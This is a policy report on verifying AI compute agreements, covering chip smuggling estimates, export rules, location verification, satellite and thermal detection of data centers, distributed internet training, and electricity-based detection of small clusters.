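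The estimate applies to a frontier model. If the number of devices fell in proportion to the size of the run, a run a hundredth as large would take 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the world's phones and computers. That is still millions of devices, far too many for a small group to buy quietly, but the margin of safety shrinks as rules cover smaller runs. Plan A also treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk. If production were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would cap sales or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, this would happen in the mid-2030s.

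### How many chips have been smuggled into China

The best real test of chip tracking so far comes from US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. Three groups have estimated how many chips reached China illegally:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
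|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

CSET's figure of "over 450,000" chips for the two years fits Epoch's estimate. The agreement between the three groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later estimates build on the first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that sellers' claims were incomplete and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected CNAS's estimate forward to 2025, and Epoch used CNAS's approach for half of its own model.

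Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales within China. The export estimate starts with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It is then adjusted down for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The sales estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gives a median of 700,000. A weighted combination of the two gives 660,000.

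Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Nobody has direct evidence of this share. Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true amount of smuggling would be a quarter more than the known cases if investigators detect 80 percent of it, and ten times the known cases if they detect 10 percent.

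Trade statistics are a useful check on smuggling estimates because they do not depend on journalists or dealers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records do not show which servers contained restricted ones. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million that Chinese companies officially own would raise China's share of the world's computing from under 6 percent to about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Epoch found in customs records.

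Smuggled chips would thus make up about 3 percent of the world's total but roughly a third of China's. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 18 times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. But the chips were spread across more than one buyer. Some dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and a buyer would have to combine many such orders to build a frontier cluster.

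The United States was restricting chips without a registry to track them, so the 3 percent loss does not show what share of chips would go missing under a registry. Commercial smugglers also caused most of the losses, and a government determined to hide chips could hide more.

### Why enforcement has struggled

In the largest case so far, US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that sent many of them on to China. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China in April and May of 2025. Epoch estimates that the full $2.5 billion of servers would contain about 80,000 chips.

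A second large case shows that a routine count can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch says it is possible that none of them reached China.

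When Epoch published its collection of allegations in April 2026, few had been proved in court. One exception was the case of the company Hao Global, in which a plea deal indicated that 1,776 H100s had reached China. A prosecution can uncover a smuggling operation's history, including shipments that nobody noticed at the time, but by then the chips are in use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to foreign buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but slowly. The bureau put a hold on shipments from Supermicro to the front company long before the indictment became public. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. AI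 Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a policy researcher who said the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

Sellers have made some checks of their own. Nvidia sent staff to check that one buyer had installed its equipment properly because the order was so large, at $120 million for about 2,400 chips. Epoch nonetheless includes the order in its list of alleged smuggling. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it gives no information about the many shipments without one.

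### What the export rules now require

The rules have changed often, and each change has altered how many chips people want to smuggle. In April 2025, the United States required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Over the next three months, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in China, according to the *Financial Times*. The government relaxed the H20 rule in July. On December 8, it announced that it would also approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever allowed China to buy (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*).

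Under a policy in force since January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews such sales case by case. Forkast lists limits on a chip's processing power and memory speed, and six conditions, including independent laboratory tests and a cap on shipments. Sellers must also check the identity of their customers and of their customers' customers. Sales under these terms would leave a much better record than smuggling, but they also increase the computing power outside the control of the country that keeps the record. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 decision helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

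On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centers abroad. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the new rule adds restrictions for more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It is meant to make it harder for companies based in those countries to train advanced models on American chips. Data centers, chip manufacturers and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Previously, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country without breaking US rules. None of the smuggling estimates include such rentals.

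The rule also requires new licenses for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get them. The licenses should give the government a more complete list of buyers in the countries where many chips seem to have disappeared. But they will not show whether a chip stays with its licensed buyer, which the Megaspeed case suggests is the most common gap in the records.

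### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Location verification is meant to show where a chip is after it is sold. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs it with a key that only that chip should have, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometers, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server.

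Suppose the server is in Singapore. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply, so a 10-millisecond reply would prove that the chip was not there. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the method is much harder to fake than satellite positioning, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The proof depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a copied key would let another device answer in its place.

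The method gives only a rough location. A 10-millisecond reply to the server in Singapore could come from anywhere in Singapore or peninsular Malaysia, or from Jakarta. Cables rarely run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delays, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Each millisecond the chip takes to process the challenge adds 100 kilometers to the radius. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in a forbidden country or that the network is busy. A chip that does not reply may be stolen, broken, switched off or in a data center that its owner keeps offline for security.

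This may be good enough for export controls, since the government mainly wants to know whether a chip has crossed into China. IAPS judges that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Such a version might also cover some chips already sold. IAPS recommends combining the checks with a central chip registry, because a measured location is useful only if the verifier knows where the chip should be.

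Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, compares five kinds of check: inspecting chips on site, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and locating them electronically by satellite, network connections or signal delay. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only on-site inspection and signal delay met all four standards.

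The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much inspections and signal delay would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. The researchers recommend signal delay as the main method, with inspections to follow up on suspicious results. But Feldgoise describes the limitations of signal delay as serious. The simulations compare the cost per chip found, and a cheap method can do well on that measure even if it misses many chips. The checks would also force smugglers to spend money on defeating them, but CSET considers it unknowable how much smuggling this would deter.

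Critics doubt that knowing a chip's location reveals much about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that governments could not track chips in real time on a large scale. CSET's proposal is less demanding because it calls for occasional checks that produce leads for investigators. But the critics are right that a verifier cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location, even if that location is correct.

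A rule on training is harder to verify than an export rule. The verifier would need to know whether a chip is in a declared data center, and a hidden data center could be a few kilometers away in the same country. Signal delay cannot reliably distinguish between the two sites. Verifiers could use it to confirm that most registered chips still exist and remain in roughly the right region, which would narrow the search for missing ones, but inspectors would have to confirm which building the chips are in.

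No US law requires location verification yet. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, which might include periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill was still a proposal at the end of October 2026, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Even if it passes, it would apply only to chips that leave the United States, and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is inside the country.

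## Finding large data centers that nobody declared

A verifier with a good chip registry might learn that 20,000 chips are missing, but it would still have to find the building they are in. Satellite images can show some of what a large number of chips needs, such as a big enough building, a power supply and cooling equipment, though not the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search matters most at the start of an agreement, because no more chips can reach hidden sites if the verifier then tracks every new chip from the factory.

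### How Epoch AI surveys data centers

The best public example of such a search is Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases. For example, a *New York Times* article alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only that some of these were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Looking for one site often reveals others. While searching for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

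A data center can look much like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top; rows of backup generators along the building; and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but to count individual fans, the researchers need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

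Permits provide some information that the images don't. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the owner's name and blueprints of the site. Operators often install enough backup generators to cover the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers. Many local governments in the United States put these documents online, but practice varies widely elsewhere.

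The next step is to estimate how much power the site can use. Operators often don't disclose this, which is why the researchers pay so much attention to cooling, as Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

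IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. For these towers, the model gives an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity.

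A second formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (rated power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

This overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that AI chips need around them. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.74, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, spread over four types of Google chip.

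### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model estimates, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors Epoch AI has found so far are smaller. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity. In other cases, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it adjusted the model to fit these reference values after finding larger errors, so the model may do worse at unfamiliar sites.

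The researchers also have to recognize the type of cooling. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. They reduce such mistakes by comparing several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

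Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to learn from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power capacity, at least where the cooling equipment is visible. They were right about the type of chip, which Epoch still has to get from disclosures or purchase estimates.

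A verifier can use the estimates to tell a 10-megawatt site from a 100-megawatt one, but they are too rough to check an operator's declaration closely. If the Omaha site had 1.4 times its estimated capacity, it could hold another 80,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as a developer needs for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

### How much of the world's computing the survey covers

Epoch's survey covered 13 sites in the United States when it was published in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of those delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first also counts chips that had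 been delivered but not yet installed. But the 2025 figure was clearly low because Epoch had studied so few sites, so it is weak evidence of how many Epoch could find.

In late November, the survey covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 megawatts per site, according to Epoch AI. Most are in the United States, but the method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

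The owners of these sites were not trying to hide them from a verifier, though some keep their names out of public records for commercial reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that developers in the United States often work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. But a developer using a holding company still applies for permits and usually connects to the grid, whereas a covert operator would try to avoid leaving such records. The 46 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of hidden sites that a verifier would find. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites even when nobody is hiding them, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

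Epoch also usually has a lead before it turns to satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photography poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look too generic to recognize. It recommends using the images to follow construction at known sites. A verifier without a lead would have to search a whole country. A government could afford the images. Commercial prices start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so one set of the cheapest images covering all of China would cost about $140 million. However, the cheapest images may not show individual fans, and somebody would have to examine every image.

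### Searching images automatically

Software could do much of this examination. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

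The sample therefore contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could start to fail at any size in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also emphasize that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis. It shows that detection is possible above 10 megawatts, but a better program or a more patient analyst might find smaller sites.

The paper does not report how many large sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. The rate of false alarms would matter a great deal in a real search. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, running it on a million large buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, roughly as many as there are data centers above 10 megawatts in the world. A government could check 1,000 buildings with better images, but it could not inspect that many in a rival's territory. The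 Federation of American Scientists still regards automatic detection as mostly conceptual, partly because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

### What disappears as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10-megawatt limit (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) to the equipment that operators use to cool sites of different sizes.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts. All the features that Epoch looks for are visible there, usually around a very large main building, unless the operator hides them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that below 50 to 100 megawatts, an operator may use part of an existing commercial or industrial building, which lacks the recognizable layout of a large campus.

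A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can still be identified by its cooling equipment. Data centers of this size typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers need only about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of cooling towers next to such a small building would stand out.

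A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need cooling towers. The operator can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have them too. Aircraft and drones can photograph the chillers from the side and in much finer detail than satellites can, but a closer view does little to distinguish a data center from these other buildings. A foreign government can also refuse to let aircraft and drones fly over its territory.

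A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container with two to six ordinary air-conditioning units. Such units are on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so nothing on the outside distinguishes the site. Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as sites shrink.

A satellite search would thus have a good chance of finding an unconcealed site large enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. It could easily miss a much smaller cluster that could do the same training in two years, or reach the European Union's threshold in 90 days. Such a site would draw about 2 megawatts and could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would be far too small for a satellite to find.

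As chips become more efficient, operators can fit more computing into a site that is hard to recognize, because the signs depend on the site's power and not on its computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at Google's Omaha site, which still has some older chips, and about 12,400 at Stargate Abilene. However, newer chips also give off more heat in the same space, which Epoch AI expects will make data centers without visible cooling equipment less and less practical.

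### When the operator is trying to hide

An operator who expects a search can remove or disguise many of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. This range is a judgment based on how each detection method works, since nobody has tested the methods against an operator trying to hide a site. They list concealment among the least studied parts of their analysis. The range matters because 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

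The AI Futures Project, which developed Plan A, has roughly estimated how much AI computing a covert project could obtain. Its calculation, quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before an agreement. The group estimates, with 80 percent probability, that such a project could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence, even if the United States enforced the agreement competently. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. *Introducing Plan A* presents the same research more optimistically, reporting that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Members of the group disagreed about covert sites while working on the estimate, and they describe their remaining uncertainty as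 substantial.

Any site of this size still needs construction, power, cooling and deliveries, and each can leave evidence.

**Construction** is easiest to see because it changes a large area over many months. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in satellite images. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may also show how many rows of computers the building will hold. Old images are easier to buy than new ones, so a verifier can look back at sites built before an agreement began. Clouds leave gaps in this record in some regions, and an operator who converts an existing building avoids most of the visible work.

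Some researchers have worried that data centers could be hidden where satellites would detect even less, including on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that only a well-resourced state could run frontier training underwater, and only at great cost and with long delays. They expect such a site to be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. They consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely choices, because technicians can reach the machines and the building work attracts less attention. Once running, those sites may be easier to detect than an underwater one, which makes their power and cooling more important to a verifier.

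**Power** for a large site comes either from the grid, which usually requires a substation and leaves records at the utility, or from on-site generators, which avoid those records but are visible from above. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center. Aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, and the company began removing the extra ones after residents complained. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have been used to count them. But the location of Colossus was already public. At an unknown site, turbines would show only that the site used a lot of power, as many factories do.

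**Cooling** is difficult to eliminate because a data center has to release its heat, but the equipment does not always look distinctive. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon was not trying to hide anything, so an operator who was could probably conceal the cooling equipment at least as well.

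Thermal cameras can detect the heat a data center gives off. The monitoring company SynMax flew a drone with such a camera over a new 50-megawatt building at a site called Vineland. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so the data center was not yet running. Satellites can make similar observations. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes an experiment in which thermal satellite images helped confirm that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably operating again. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be enough to see useful signs of a data center, but leaves the question to future research.

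In both the drone flight and the North Korean case, the analysts already knew which building to examine. Many factories are warm too, so heat alone would not identify a data center in an industrial area. Thermal images would be more useful for checking a building whose owner says it is empty or used for storage.

Deliveries are the weakest visible sign. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, which ordinary trucks could deliver over several months. Teague and colleagues expect shipments and staff movements at a disguised industrial site to look unremarkable. A verifier is more likely to notice the purchases in sales and customs records than the trucks themselves. Deliveries would continue after the site opened, because large clusters regularly need replacement parts.

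### What intelligence agencies could add

Governments have sources that public researchers lack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists several that a state could use without another state's permission. Besides satellite photography and thermal imaging, they include energy monitoring, customs data, records of large financial transactions, and informants. These sources can support one another. A warm building is weak evidence by itself, but it is much more suspicious if its owner has also bought transformers and network equipment through a shell company.

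Some familiar methods of espionage would be less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy data traffic between chips stays inside a training cluster. The site exchanges much less data with the outside world, and a careful operator could eliminate the revealing part. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery might reveal an underground site, but an agency has to place them nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion but are not practical for searching a whole country. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes satellites that locate ships by their radar signals even after the crews switch off their tracking devices, but a data center has no similar need to transmit.

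AI may make it practical to find data centers without a lead. The Cipher Brief describes a proposed system in which an analyst could type a description of a facility and a model would search images of the entire globe for matches. The system could also pick out new construction by comparing images from different years. The proposal gives no measured results for data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods is hard to estimate from public information. Agencies may have better images and software than anything researchers have published, so the limit of 10 megawatts is probably too pessimistic for them when operators aren't hiding their sites. It is much less clear how much this advantage would help against an operator who knows what the agencies are looking for.

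Nuclear inspections provide the closest precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect some major violations under an early system designed around declared facilities. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures. This is encouraging, but the record leaves out any violations that nobody discovered.

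## Finding training spread over many small sites

Analysts can identify a data center in satellite images by its size, cooling equipment and power supply. If a developer divided one training run among a hundred small buildings, none of them would look unusual. Splitting a run this way used to be impractical because the chips exchange corrections after every batch of data, and only the links inside a data center were fast enough. Newer methods need so little communication that developers can train a model over ordinary internet connections. A verifier has to judge how large such a run could become and find another way to locate the sites.

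### How developers split a run

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different data. After a fixed number of steps, each site calculates how much its copy has changed, compresses the result and sends it to the others. All the sites then apply the same update:

new shared model = old shared model + average of the changes made at each site

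*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, and then started the next round from the new shared model. Their chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. Each round covered 30 training steps, so the sites exchanged data a thirtieth as often as in ordinary training. They also sent only the largest changes, coarsely rounded, which made each update more than 146 times smaller. Each site saved what it left out and added it to later updates. Together, the less frequent exchanges and smaller updates reduced traffic by a factor of more than 4,000.

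Splitting a run also wastes some computation. The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them usually gives a worse model than training a single copy on all the data. In the simplest form of the method, each site has to fit the whole model into its chips' memory, so a small site can only train a fairly small model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* distinguishes between linking a company's own giant data centers and pooling many small sites over the internet. A large company might link its data centers because it cannot get enough power in one place. Rahman cites an analysis of one such design, with 23 large data centers, 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. A verifier could see all of those sites from space, but a run spread over many small sites would be harder to find.

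### The largest runs so far

The largest published run of that kind in Rahman's review is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI and its collaborators described in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did at some point, and on average about 17 contributed to each update. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the draft treaty's registration limit of 16.

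On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the two models were trained on different data and with different methods. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls Covenant-72B a fairly standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

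A more recent open run was much smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes how the company Pluralis and volunteers trained a model with 8 billion parameters between May 14 and June 23, 2026, using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares these runs with some that did not pool small sites over the internet:

| Training run | FLOP | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (over the internet) | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.06 |
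| INTELLECT-1 (over the internet) | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B (over the internet) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned total) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 138 |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B. Even Marin, a research project using donated computing power, has gone well beyond Covenant-72B's scale. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation's gift supports the run, which the public can follow as it happens. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses eleven racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 1,800 H100-equivalents, for roughly three months.

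Training over the internet is growing quickly, but so is frontier training. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about 15 months later. If frontier runs kept doubling every six months, they would have grown almost sixfold in that time. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give little sign that internet training is catching up.

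### How large a covert run could become

Rahman modeled a developer who keeps every site below the draft treaty's registration limit, and found that the hardware to exceed the legal thresholds would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's threshold), $31 million for 10^25 (the EU's) and $3.8 billion for 10^26 (California's). At the same prices, a single cluster could do these runs in two years for about $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Splitting the run therefore adds little to the cost at the draft treaty's threshold, triples it at the EU's and multiplies it by almost 40 at California's.

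The largest of these runs would also produce a weaker model than that much computation usually does. The model has to be small enough for the sites to hold, so most of the extra training does little to improve it. Rahman calculates that the 10^26 FLOP run would match the quality of a conventional run of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would still have broken California's reporting rule.

These results extrapolate far beyond anything developers have tried. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a useful check on model size, and its compression worked much better than Rahman had assumed. But it used only about 17 copies, so it did not test the effect of averaging hundreds or thousands,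 which is the largest source of waste in most of the modeled runs. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good training data, more than developers have assembled from the open web.

The cost of the largest run is especially uncertain. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, assumed internet connections ten times as fast, and found that a 10^26 run needed only about a sixteenth as many sites. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost roughly $240 million instead of $3.8 billion, which many more companies could afford.

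Rahman recommends that registration depend on the total memory of a site's AI chips as well as their speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a site could hold a large model and still fall below a limit based on speed alone. In Rahman's model, a limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. The limit would affect few other people, since ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers have much less memory.

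Monitoring internet traffic is less promising. Most traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider could see only how much data a site sends and where it goes. Rahman estimates that the sites in a 10^25 run could each use less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American connection downloads at 310 and uploads at 57. Rahman rates this monitoring as very ineffective against both private groups and states. Limiting everybody's connection speed would hinder distributed training, but it would also harm the public severely.

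### What the electricity grid can reveal

Small sites are easier to detect by their electricity use than by satellite. The largest site that an owner could leave unregistered under the draft treaty would have 16 H100s. In practice, each H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, or 16 kilowatts in total. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, which brings the site's continuous draw to about 26 kilowatts. The average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the site would use as much electricity as about twenty homes.

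Parshall concludes that such a site would stand out if it ran on a residential meter. It would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year. Utilities already notice much smaller loads. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high consumption to help find indoor cannabis farms. According to court filings, by 2023 it was flagging homes that used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts. A 16-chip site would use about seven times as much.

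A business can easily use 26 kilowatts, so the verifier also has to look at when it uses them. One simple measure is the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power

An office that peaks at 100 kilowatts during the day and averages 50 over the month has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business. Training continues day and night, so its load factor is close to 1. A developer who trained for only half the day would need twice as many chips to finish on time.

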